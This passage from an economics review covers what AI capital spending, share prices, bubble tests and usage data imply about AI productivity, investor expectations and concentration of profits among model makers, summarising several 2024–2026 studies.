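| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
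| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Spending on telecommunications networks peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2027 figure is the least certain, because none of the five companies had published a budget for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts and from managers' statements about demand.

They then asked how productive AI equipment would have to be to justify this spending. A company should keep buying equipment until the last machine earns just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. They set the wear at 25% a year, because servers last about four years, and the required return at 15%. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to the equipment's productivity.

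Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Now let productivity rise by a factor of *B*. The companies want 620 × *B* of equipment, which they build up in the first year and maintain for three more:

spending over four years = 620 × (0.25 + *B* − 1 + 0.75 × *B*)

Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which makes *B* about 2.7. Managers are therefore investing as if AI had made their equipment and staff 2.7 times as productive.

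Different inputs change the result moderately. If spending in 2027 only matches 2026, the formula gives 2.4. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half has continued unchanged, it gives 4.4. A fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would explain some of the extra equipment and reduce *B* to about 2.2. Such a fall affects investment much less than it affects share prices, because a server has to earn back its cost within a few years. Investment is therefore better evidence than share prices of what companies expect to earn soon, but it contains little information about the distant profits that make up most of an AI company's value.

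### From one boom to three

A single boom of this size would add about 5% to US GDP by 2030, on top of ordinary growth. The effect is modest because the AI sector started at only about 3% of the economy. But Wachter and Wachter also allow for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards, $ billion |
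|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

The average is about 26% of extra GDP. For comparison, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

Most of that 26% comes from the 50% probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and did not derive it from investment or prices. With a 10% chance of a boom in each year, the average would be about 8.5%. The investment evidence supports only the first boom.

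In the first row, where no further boom comes, yearly investment settles about 60% below the 2027 estimate, even though the first boom was real and managers were right to invest. Companies that sell AI chips would lose much of their business, which is a risk for shareholders.

The model uses share prices only for the period after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 paid yearly dividends worth 1.06% of its price. Wachter and Wachter assume investors require an 8% return after inflation, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. In the model, a boom adds 169% to productivity, so a chance of about 4% each year would produce that growth on average.

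This is the weakest step. It attributes all the growth to AI, although dividends also grew before AI. If 2 of the 7 points are ordinary growth, the yearly chance of a boom falls to about 3%. The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks, which are another way companies pay shareholders. Finally, the calculation assumes the explanation in the first row of the opening table, that share prices are high because investors correctly expect high profits.

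### Are the managers right?

Investment reveals what managers believe, and they can be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need. Wachter and Wachter write that the current building programme will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the productivity boom does not appear.

Competition can also cause companies to invest too much as a group, even if each one behaves sensibly. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve half the market, together they have built two and a half times what the market needs. Wachter and Wachter tested how much this could matter by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. The spending then implies a productivity gain of 2.0 times at Amazon, 2.5 at Meta, 3.1 at Alphabet, 3.6 at Microsoft and 6.1 at Oracle. So even managers who expect to beat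 all their rivals must believe in a large gain. They can't all win, and the losers' data centres would earn much less than planned.

A company may also invest to protect what it already has. Suppose a search company earns 100 a year and would lose half of that to a rival with better AI. It would be better off spending 40 a year to prevent the loss, even though its profit would never rise above 100. In the model, this spending would count as evidence of higher productivity.

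The five companies' plans also depend partly on the AI companies' promises. The 2027 estimate for Amazon is based partly on the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use. Those two companies can pay only if their customers or investors provide the money, so high valuations for AI companies help support the investment that seems to confirm those valuations.

The estimated productivity gain of 2.7 could also be too low. Cautious managers may invest less than would be profitable, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

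Wachter and Wachter regard American railways as the closest precedent. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, while GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. Railway companies abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades later, when cars and motorways had replaced many trains. The comparison makes AI investment look better than it is in one respect, because a server left unused for four years is nearly worthless, whereas a railway built too early could still be useful if demand took twenty years to arrive.

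### AI shares as insurance

In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors demand a higher return on AI shares because those shares pay most when everyone is already rich. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers the opposite case, where AI advances suddenly and takes away much of what ordinary people earn. AI shares would then pay out when their owners most needed the money, as fire insurance does after a fire. Investors would accept a lower average return on them, which means paying a higher price.

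Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, calls this event a negative singularity. With his parameters, it has these effects:

- Total consumption rises by 50%, but the share of it that goes to the typical household halves. The household's consumption is therefore 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it was.
- At a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 1 ÷ 0.75⁴ = 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption.
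- AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Since total dividends also grow by 50%, AI dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends grow by only 20%.

Even a small yearly chance of the event therefore has a large effect on the price-dividend ratio (the share price divided by the yearly dividend).

| Yearly chance of the event | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares ÷ other shares |
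|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and one such event in five kills everyone | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With a 1% chance and no extinction risk, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Extinction risk lowers both prices, as it does bond prices.

The argument depends on households being unable to buy enough AI shares to share fully in the gains. Chen argues that they can't because founders and early investors own much of the equity, and some of the companies that will profit do not exist yet. If households could buy all of this equity, their consumption would rise by 50% along with everyone else's, and AI shares would be only about 4% more expensive than other shares, relative to their dividends. Anthropic's flotation gave the public access to a little of this equity, though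 insiders still hold most of the company's shares.

The doubling illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size. Chen chose the 1% probability and the severity of the event rather than inferring them from prices. His price-dividend ratios are also far below the S&P 500's 94, and his parameters imply a safe real interest rate above 10%, more than three times the ten-year real yield in early December 2026.

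AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix about the process, picked the best of five drafts, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. He admits that one result, about when households would try to block AI development, is incorrect as printed because of a flaw in his instructions. That error does not affect the table above, which follows from the model's equations. But at a 1% chance, the paper's shortcut formula puts the ratio for AI shares at about 76 instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that AI dividends triple again at every later singularity, which is impossible once AI companies pay most of the dividends in the economy.

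The insurance explanation can be tested against investors' returns, because it implies that AI shares earn less on average than other shares. With a 1% chance of a singularity, Chen's model gives an average return of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. The gap is wider in years without a singularity.

### Which companies gained from AI?

So far, shares that move with AI use have had higher returns than others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) builds a weekly measure of AI use from January 2024 to April 2026, based on growth in tokens, spending and users on OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The paper then estimates how closely each company's share price moved with this measure.

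The 20% of companies with the most positive link returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the 20% with the most negative link, or more than 30 points a year. The gap fell to 0.343 points a week when Borri and colleagues excluded the weeks when leading developers released models.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that investors accept low returns on AI shares, because returns over a little more than two years can differ greatly from what investors expected. Thirty points a year is very unlikely to be a fair reward for risk, since Wachter and Wachter put the normal reward for owning shares at 5. More probably, prices adjusted as investors kept learning which companies AI would help and which it would hurt. The ranking also doesn't separate AI companies from the rest, since retailers had the most positive links. Chen's explanation could still be right about the shares of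 AI developers and chipmakers.

In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) studied how investors first reacted to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, to find out whether companies gain when AI can do their employees' work. They had a language model rate 19,265 tasks from 923 occupations by whether ChatGPT or tools built on it could help people do them much faster. They then used millions of online employee profiles to work out how much of each listed US company's work consisted of such tasks, and sorted the companies into five groups.

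Over the next two weeks, the most exposed group returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than the least exposed group, almost 5% in total. The gap remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, left out technology companies, or allowed for AI in the companies' own products. It was larger among companies that owned a lot of data. An earlier version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), found that the gap had grown to more than 9% by the end of March 2023. It also found that finance and transport companies lost value overall.

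Investors apparently expected companies to save on staff, and the job market later moved in that direction. After the release, occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 8% fewer job advertisements and 0.6% lower hourly pay. Both effects were stronger where AI could do a job's core tasks rather than its minor ones. This is a mild form of the shift in income from workers to shareholders that Chen's households fear.

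A gain of 5% does not require a belief in transformative AI. A company that is worth 100, earns 5 a year and pays 50 in wages would have to earn another 0.25 a year, or half a percent of its wage bill, to be worth 105 at the same multiple of earnings. The study also compares companies with one another, so it can't show whether AI raised the value of the market as a whole. It covers only one event, and the same two weeks brought new US inflation figures and a Federal Reserve decision. These may have affected the groups differently, although the gap remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues allowed for five standard influences on share returns.

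### Why prices can rise and fall without anyone being irrational

Shares in railway, electronics, biotechnology and internet companies all rose steeply and then fell steeply. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that rational investors could produce this pattern, which many people see as proof of collective folly.

At first nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, and only a few small companies try it out. If they fail, their failure hardly affects the rest of the economy. Investors can spread this kind of risk across many shares, so they don't demand much extra return for it. As good results come in, expected profits and share prices rise.

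But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth then depends on how well it works, and investors can no longer avoid that risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return, which pushes prices down. The next table uses invented numbers for a share that makes one payment in ten years.

| Stage | Expected payment | Discount rate | Price |
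|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 100 | 6% | 56 |
| Trials go well, wide adoption still doubtful | 160 | 7% | 81 |
| Wide adoption almost certain | 180 | 12% | 58 |

The price rises by 46% and then falls by 29%, although the expected payment increases at every stage. For simplicity, the payment is always ten years away.

Investors in the model don't sell before the fall because they never expect one, since they don't know in advance whether the economy will adopt the technology. Most new technologies stay small, and their shares never go through the last stage. Historians study the few that succeeded, so they see the same rise and fall repeatedly and conclude that investors should have expected it.

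Pástor and Veronesi checked the model against the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market, and its volatility tripled. Volatility doubled even among the older companies on other exchanges. US productivity growth then accelerated, as expected once an economy has adopted a better technology. They also found a similar pattern in railway shares before 1857.

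This is good evidence that risk increased, but weaker evidence about the cause. Shares also become more volatile when a speculative boom collapses, and no independent record shows when wide adoption of the internet became certain. Overpricing and rising risk could also have occurred together.

If the theory applies to AI, the first stage is over, since investment worth 2.4% of GDP is too large to be a small trial. Investors would then already be asking for higher returns on AI shares, and further good news about AI could lower the prices of those shares. In Chen's model, by contrast, investors accept lower returns as a singularity becomes more likely. The two models differ on whether the typical shareholder will be richer or poorer if AI succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi assume that everyone shares in the gains, while Chen assumes that most people do not.

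### What a bubble test measures

In economics, a bubble is the part of a price that expected future cash cannot justify. Investors pay it because they hope to sell to somebody else for more. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of methods for studying AI shares, write the price as:

price = fundamental value + bubble

If investors know about the bubble and still hold the share, the bubble has to keep growing at the return they require. It therefore becomes an ever larger part of the price, which grows faster and faster. Statistical tests look for this acceleration. In simplified form, they estimate *δ* in:

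price today = *δ* × price yesterday + random change

If *δ* is 1, the price moves up and down at random. If it is clearly above 1, each rise tends to bring a larger one, and economists call the price explosive. The best-known version, by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, runs the test over many periods to find when an explosive phase began and ended. Central banks use it to watch for bubbles.

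But a new technology can make the fundamental value accelerate too. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated share prices in an economy where a new technology temporarily speeds up dividend growth. The simulations contained no bubble, and the standard bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of them. It did so in 93% when they applied it to prices with the trend removed, and in 100% with price-dividend ratios.

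An alarm from such a test is very weak evidence of a bubble. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a bubble, and the test detects 80% of real bubbles. An alarm would raise that chance to 87% if the test gave false alarms 5% of the time when there is no bubble, but would lower it slightly, to 27%, if it gave them 93% of the time.

### Results for the AI boom

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how much of the movement in share prices could be explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, removing that part, and testing the rest. For the dot-com boom, the corrected test still detects explosive prices from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash, but no longer detects them in May 1996. For the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, it detects no explosive prices in the market index, though it does in the shares of Tesla and Apple.

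The reassuring result for AI is less solid than the alarming one for the dot-com boom. High share prices encourage companies to invest and file patents, so the correction can remove part of a bubble along with the fundamentals. Signs of a bubble that remain after the correction are therefore strong evidence, but their absence does not prove that there was no bubble. This matters a good deal for AI because people disagree about whether the investment is wise. If technology companies are overbuilding data centres, the corrected test counts the overbuilding as a reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues also found that the relation between share prices and the three technology measures changed over time.

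Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, addressed a different source of false alarms. The older tests assume constant volatility, so they can mistake a volatile period for an explosive one. An early version of the test flagged 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies between 2022 and 2026. A version that allows for changing volatility flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Palantir and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron. It did not flag the Nasdaq index. Since the test has a false-alarm rate of about 10%, one of the six could easily be due to chance.

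Explosive phases in the share prices of Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still under way when the study ended. Sarkar and Wells call these phases bubbles but, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not try to remove the effect of rising profits. Micron's phase began when investors realised its memory chips had become a scarce part of AI computers. Such a discovery can make a share price accelerate without pushing it above what the company is worth.

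Nvidia shows how misleading the word "bubble" can be. By this test, its bubble began in November 2023, after unexpectedly good results, and collapsed in September 2024, but the "collapse" was only the end of the acceleration in its share price. The shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, and by March 2026 the company was worth $4.49 trillion. According to Wang and Chen, its data-centre business then had quarterly revenue of $75.2 billion, so much of the earlier rise turned out to have a basis in sales.

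Both corrected tests indicate that the broad indexes were not explosive, but their results for single companies differ. Apple, for example, fails one test and passes the other. The studies use different periods and methods, so neither result refutes the other, but an investor could not rely on either to decide which share to sell.

A share can also be badly overpriced without explosive price growth. If investors always paid twice what a company was worth, its price would grow exactly as fast as its value, and the tests would not detect the overpricing. The tests also need a long record of daily prices, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has.

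Wang and Chen recommend judging each part of the industry separately and combining price tests with evidence on revenue, investment and investors' mood, because any estimate of a company's value may be wrong. They think bubbles are most likely among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and less likely among the large suppliers of chips and computing.

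A high risk of a crash does not prove that a share price is too high. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found in 2019 that industries whose shares had risen very sharply were more likely to crash, but did not have lower returns on average. Suppose a share has a 40% chance of losing half its value and a 60% chance of gaining half. Its average return is 10%, which may be fair compensation for the risk, even though four in ten such shares will later look like obvious bubbles.

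## Do prices imply that a few companies will take most of the profits?

In early December 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Anyone who pays these prices must expect each company to make large profits on average across possible outcomes. But the prices are consistent both with one company driving out the other and with the two sharing the market for decades.

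Concentration can mean several things. One or two model makers may earn nearly all of the profits from making models. One layer of the industry (chips, clouds, models or applications) may earn most of the industry's profits. Or suppliers as a group may keep most of the benefits of AI, rather than their customers. One kind of concentration does not guarantee another. For example, four airlines carry most US passengers, but the industry has made little money over its history, and travellers have received most of the benefit.

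### A contest and a split can have the same price

Suppose one company will eventually win a prize worth *W* today, and company *i* wins it with probability *p*. Then:

value of company *i* = *p* × *W*

Two companies worth $1 trillion each fit an even contest for $2 trillion, but they also fit several other beliefs.

| What investors expect | Total profits, valued today | Value of each company |
|---|---|---|
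| One of the two wins everything, with even chances | $2 trillion | 50% × $2 trillion = $1 trillion |
| Each keeps half for good | $2 trillion | Half of $2 trillion = $1 trillion |
| Each has a 25% chance of winning everything, and otherwise a third company wins | $4 trillion | 25% × $4 trillion = $1 trillion |
| A 10% chance of a huge market that they share equally, and otherwise nothing | $20 trillion or nothing | 10% × $10 trillion = $1 trillion |

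In every row, the price is the company's share of total profits multiplied by those profits, averaged over all possible futures. Many combinations of shares and totals give the same price.

The return investors demand does not show which belief they hold either. An investor who owns both companies has $2 trillion in each of the first two rows, so a pure contest adds no risk to a diversified portfolio and should not earn an extra return.

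Unequal prices are some evidence of relative strength. Anthropic accounts for about 64% of the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI. If investors apply the same discount rate to both, they may think Anthropic has a 64% chance of beating OpenAI, or expect it to earn 64% of the two companies' profits.

### What could separate a contest from a split?

Rivals' share prices may react to each other's news. Suppose companies A and B have equal chances of winning a contest for $2 trillion, and A releases a much better model that raises its chance to 60%.

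| Effect on the prize | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.20 trillion | $0.80 trillion |
| Grows to $2.2 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| Grows to $2.6 trillion | $1.56 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

B's chance of winning falls in every row, but its shares rise in the last row because the release also makes the whole market look more valuable. The share prices of fierce rivals can therefore rise together. Moves in opposite directions are good evidence of rivalry, but they don't show that the companies are competing for the whole market, because a lasting 60% share gives the same figures as a 60% chance of winning all of it.

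Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied US companies between 1981 and 2001 in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They found that a company's market value rose when others working on similar technology did more research, and fell when sellers of competing products did. They could separate the two effects because many of the companies shared a technology but not customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic share both.

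Björkegren, whose main result was about bond yields, also looked at share prices around AI releases. Shares in US technology companies closely associated with AI may have done worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time, and by 4 December 2026 Anthropic's shares had traded on eleven days.

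Option prices could be more informative. An option to buy gives its owner the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. The next table compares an option to buy one company for $1.5 trillion with an option to buy both together for $3 trillion. It treats each company as a single share and ignores interest.

| What investors expect | Option on one company | Option on both together |
|---|---|---|
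| An even contest for $2 trillion | $0.25 trillion | 0 |
| An equal split of $2 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| An equal split of either $4 trillion or nothing, with even chances | $0.25 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

Each company is worth $1 trillion today in all three rows. In a contest, the single option is valuable because the company may end up worth $2 trillion, but the joint option is worthless because the pair is always worth $2 trillion. If investors are mainly unsure how large the market will be, both options are valuable. The test requires OpenAI to be listed too. Exchange-traded options also rarely last more than about three years, and the contest could take longer.

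Average profit forecasts are less useful. If two companies will earn a combined 100 a year, analysts should forecast 50 for each, whether the companies will split the profits equally or each has an even chance of taking them all. Forecasts for both companies in the same scenario would help distinguish these cases. Khan has published scenarios for Anthropic, but an investor would also need to know what OpenAI is worth in each of them.

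### The case for a few winners

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes current competition among model makers as fierce but also finds strong economies of scale. A developer trains a model once and can spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose it costs 10 a year to develop a competitive model and 1 to serve each customer. A developer with ten customers spends 2 per customer, and one with two customers spends 6. If both charge 2.5 per customer, the larger developer makes a profit of 5 and the smaller one loses 7.

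A growing market may not support more developers. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when companies compete by spending on quality, the leaders spend more as the market grows. If the industry's gross profits are 60 a year and each developer must spend 10 a year to stay at the frontier, six can break even. If gross profits rise to 600 and competition raises that cost to 100, still only six can break even. In both cases the market is concentrated, but none of the six makes a profit after paying to stay at the frontier.

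Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip towards one developer, for example because it has more users to learn from. AI that does AI research could have a similar effect. If a follower stays four months behind the leader while AI makes research three times as fast, those four months will contain as much progress as a year did before.

Newcomers also need compute. In July 2026 Rolfes estimated that buyers had already claimed about 98% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips. He also estimated that about 95% of advanced chip packaging and about 95% of approved power for data centres were in use. With so little left, even a well-funded new developer could struggle to get enough machines.

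### Who owns what a model maker needs?

David Teece's 1986 article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* argues that who profits from an invention depends mainly on how easily others can copy it and who owns the complementary assets, meaning whatever else is needed to sell it. His examples include EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, but lacked the training, servicing and sales organisation that hospitals needed. Companies such as General Electric had these, and EMI left the scanner business within eight years.

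Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied this reasoning to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They argued that developers cannot easily stop others from learning their methods, but that large technology companies control the computers, data and distribution. They therefore expected a concentrated market in which these companies would keep newcomers in subordinate roles.

So far they have been about half right. OpenAI and Anthropic were both newcomers, and each is now worth more than $1 trillion. But Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. All three can therefore profit from a successful model maker as both suppliers and shareholders.

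Azoulay and colleagues thought open models might depend on a technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta did this with its Llama models, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have since become major suppliers of open models. American incumbents control neither these developers nor the weights they publish, which makes it harder to keep competitors out of the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to acquire complementary assets. Rolfes expects a large advantage for whoever owns the program that gives AI agents permission to work in a company's systems. The owner could send difficult steps to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model, without the customer choosing or noticing. Google is a strong competitor because it makes its own chips and can offer AI through its search engine and office software.

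### What customers bought in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public evidence on competition among models. It combines OpenRouter data on prices and usage with records of companies that used Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025.

The number of developers on OpenRouter nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, but 75 of the 85 made open models. The other ten made closed models, and their number had not changed since April. The number of companies that run models for others grew even faster, from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Any of them can offer an open model, so customers may have more than 20 sellers of the same weights to choose from.

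Open models cost 87% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but their share of tokens, which rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, fell back to 25% by December. Customers who paid more for closed models presumably got something that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, privacy or support.

The leading company changed several times during the year. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early on, Google's passed 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share after releasing a cheap coding model in late August. The ten most-used models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February.

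Demirer and colleagues also calculated the standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

concentration index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

On the concentration index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. The index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many types of work, including programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. It was much lower for all work combined, because different developers led in different fields. If this persists, developers are more likely to divide the market by field than to compete for all of it. But the leaders within each field changed often, so none yet had a secure position.

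### How easily do customers switch?

In the Azure records, the share of companies that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years, but most of those companies still did more than 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly trying out the other models. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these figures are weak evidence about switching between developers.

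When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of the previous Sonnet model on OpenRouter fell almost as much as usage of the new one rose, and rivals' models lost little. Anthropic's customers readily moved to a newer Claude, so the fact that customers can switch models easily does not necessarily mean they will leave a developer.

The study measured how buyers respond to prices by comparing companies that sell the same open model. This response, called the elasticity, is the percentage change in tokens sold for a 1% change in price.

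| What the comparison accounts for, besides speed and other service features | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| Changes in each model's popularity, and each seller's usual sales of it | −1.11 |

The −0.55 estimate understates how much sales respond to price because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. At an elasticity of −1.11, a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, and its revenue rises by about 1%. Some of those tokens come from competing sellers, so if all sellers cut their prices together, sales would rise less and total revenue would fall in the short run. Over several years, lower prices may also lead companies to find new uses for AI, which this method cannot measure.

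An elasticity near one is surprisingly small for sellers of identical weights. Differences in speed and reliability probably make buyers less sensitive to price. OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for many requests, partly by price, so the estimate reflects the software's choices as well as customers' decisions. The comparison covers only sellers of open models, so we cannot use it to predict how many customers would leave Claude for ChatGPT after a price increase.

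### Market shares in late 2026

Figures from two companies show how much the answer depends on what one counts. OpenRouter publishes each developer's share of requests. Ramp, which provides company cards and payment services, counts how many of its business customers pay each developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports the October figures.

| Developer | Share of OpenRouter requests, week of 19 October 2026 | Share of Ramp businesses that paid it, October 2026 |
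|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5% | |
| OpenAI | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Z.ai | 10.7% | |
| Anthropic | 5.5% | 44.8% |
| SpaceX's AI business | | 6.3% |

Measured by requests, OpenRouter's market has a concentration index of about 1,630, about what six developers of equal size would produce. Open models have gained ground since Demirer and colleagues' study. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts their share of tokens at 69.1%, counting only requests for which OpenRouter names the model.

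But a developer's share of requests or tokens is a poor guide to its share of income. A developer with 5.5% of requests would receive more than half of all spending if its average request cost twenty times as much as everyone else's. Kharazian found that the most expensive model families from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from September. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

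According to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), 52% of businesses that used either OpenAI or Anthropic used both. The share of businesses using Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July. Easy switching forces a leader to keep improving, but it also lets a better product win customers very quickly. It is therefore stronger evidence against one company staying dominant than against a market with one leader at a time.

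Cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. But a business can keep paying either company while moving most of its work to a cheaper model. Ramp also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If this is typical, the two companies' profits depend on a small group of heavy users with good reason to compare prices.

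### How much will customers keep?

Open models can limit suppliers' profits even if few customers use them. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 to a business, while an open one is worth 90 and costs 5. The business gains 85 from the open model, so the closed model's owner can charge at most 15:

highest price of the closed model = its extra value + price of the open model

If the open model improves until it is worth 98, the maximum falls to 7. The business may still use the closed model, in which case market shares would not change, but the business would keep more of the benefit.

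The pricing model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that customers who gain little from AI will choose cheap open models and those who gain most will stay with premium ones. The closed developer should then cut its prices for customers in between. Rolfes also expects ordinary mid-priced models to fare worst, and argues that price cuts generally benefit the companies that use AI at the expense of the developers that sell it.

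Without strong competition, suppliers could keep much more. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, considers companies that replace workers with AI from a supplier with market power. For example, if AI does work that costs a company 100 in wages and the supplier charges 95, the company saves only 5 and has little room to cut its prices. Consumers then gain almost nothing, while the displaced workers have to find other jobs.

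History suggests that customers usually keep most of the benefit of an innovation. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators' profits above a normal return were only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic need about $700 billion a year in free cash flow around 2036. If that were 2.2% of the benefit of their products, the total benefit would be about $32 trillion a year, roughly the present size of the US economy. Nordhaus's figure is an average that includes many easily copied innovations, so a company with a strong position could keep much more. But investors who pay these prices have to expect either an enormous benefit or an unusually large share of it.

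### The DeepSeek shock of 27 January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had said in December that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, which left out earlier research and the cost of buying chips. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app reached the top of the US download charts, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

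| Layer | Changes in share prices on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17%, Broadcom −17% |
| Electricity for data centres | Vistra −28%, Constellation −21% |
| Clouds | Oracle −14%, Alphabet −4%, Microsoft −2%, Amazon 0% |
| Companies that put AI in their own products | Salesforce +4%, Apple +3%, Meta +2% |

The gains of Apple, Meta and Salesforce seem too small to fully support the simplest interpretation, that investors expected profits to move from the suppliers of AI to its users. Together the three gained about $150 billion, a quarter of what Nvidia alone lost. Investors may have expected most of the benefit to go to consumers and unlisted companies, or expected lower total profits from AI. Apple's gain may also have had little to do with AI, since investors often buy shares in large, stable companies when others fall.

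Several different beliefs could explain Nvidia's fall:

- Developers would need fewer chips for the same work.
- Cheap open models would reduce the income of American developers, which could then afford fewer chips.
- Nvidia's best chips were less important than investors had thought, because DeepSeek had succeeded with the weaker versions that US export rules allowed it to buy.
- Other investors were selling, and anyone with large gains on Nvidia had reason to sell quickly.

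Share prices from one day cannot distinguish between these beliefs, because each would explain a large fall in Nvidia's shares. The fall in electricity companies' shares fits lower demand for computing better than a problem specific to Nvidia's chips. But demand for electricity would also fall if American developers had less money to spend.

There were also no share prices for the companies most directly affected by DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation of the previous October, and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, more than three times its valuation in early 2024. These investors did not expect DeepSeek to leave American developers without profits.

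Timing is another difficulty, because R1 had been public for four trading days before the crash and the estimate of its training cost had been public for a month. The market seems to have reacted to the attention the model received rather than to its release, so a study of prices on release day would have missed the reaction. Ten-year Treasury yields also fell by about 0.1 percentage points on 27 January, whereas Björkegren found that yields rose on average around open releases.

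Nvidia's shares gained 9% the next day and were back above their old price by June 2025. The five largest builders of data centres invested over two thirds more in 2025 than in 2024. This is strong evidence against an early fall in demand for chips. It is weaker evidence about model makers' prices and profits, because they can buy more chips even while competition reduces what they earn from them.

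### Which layer earns the profits now?

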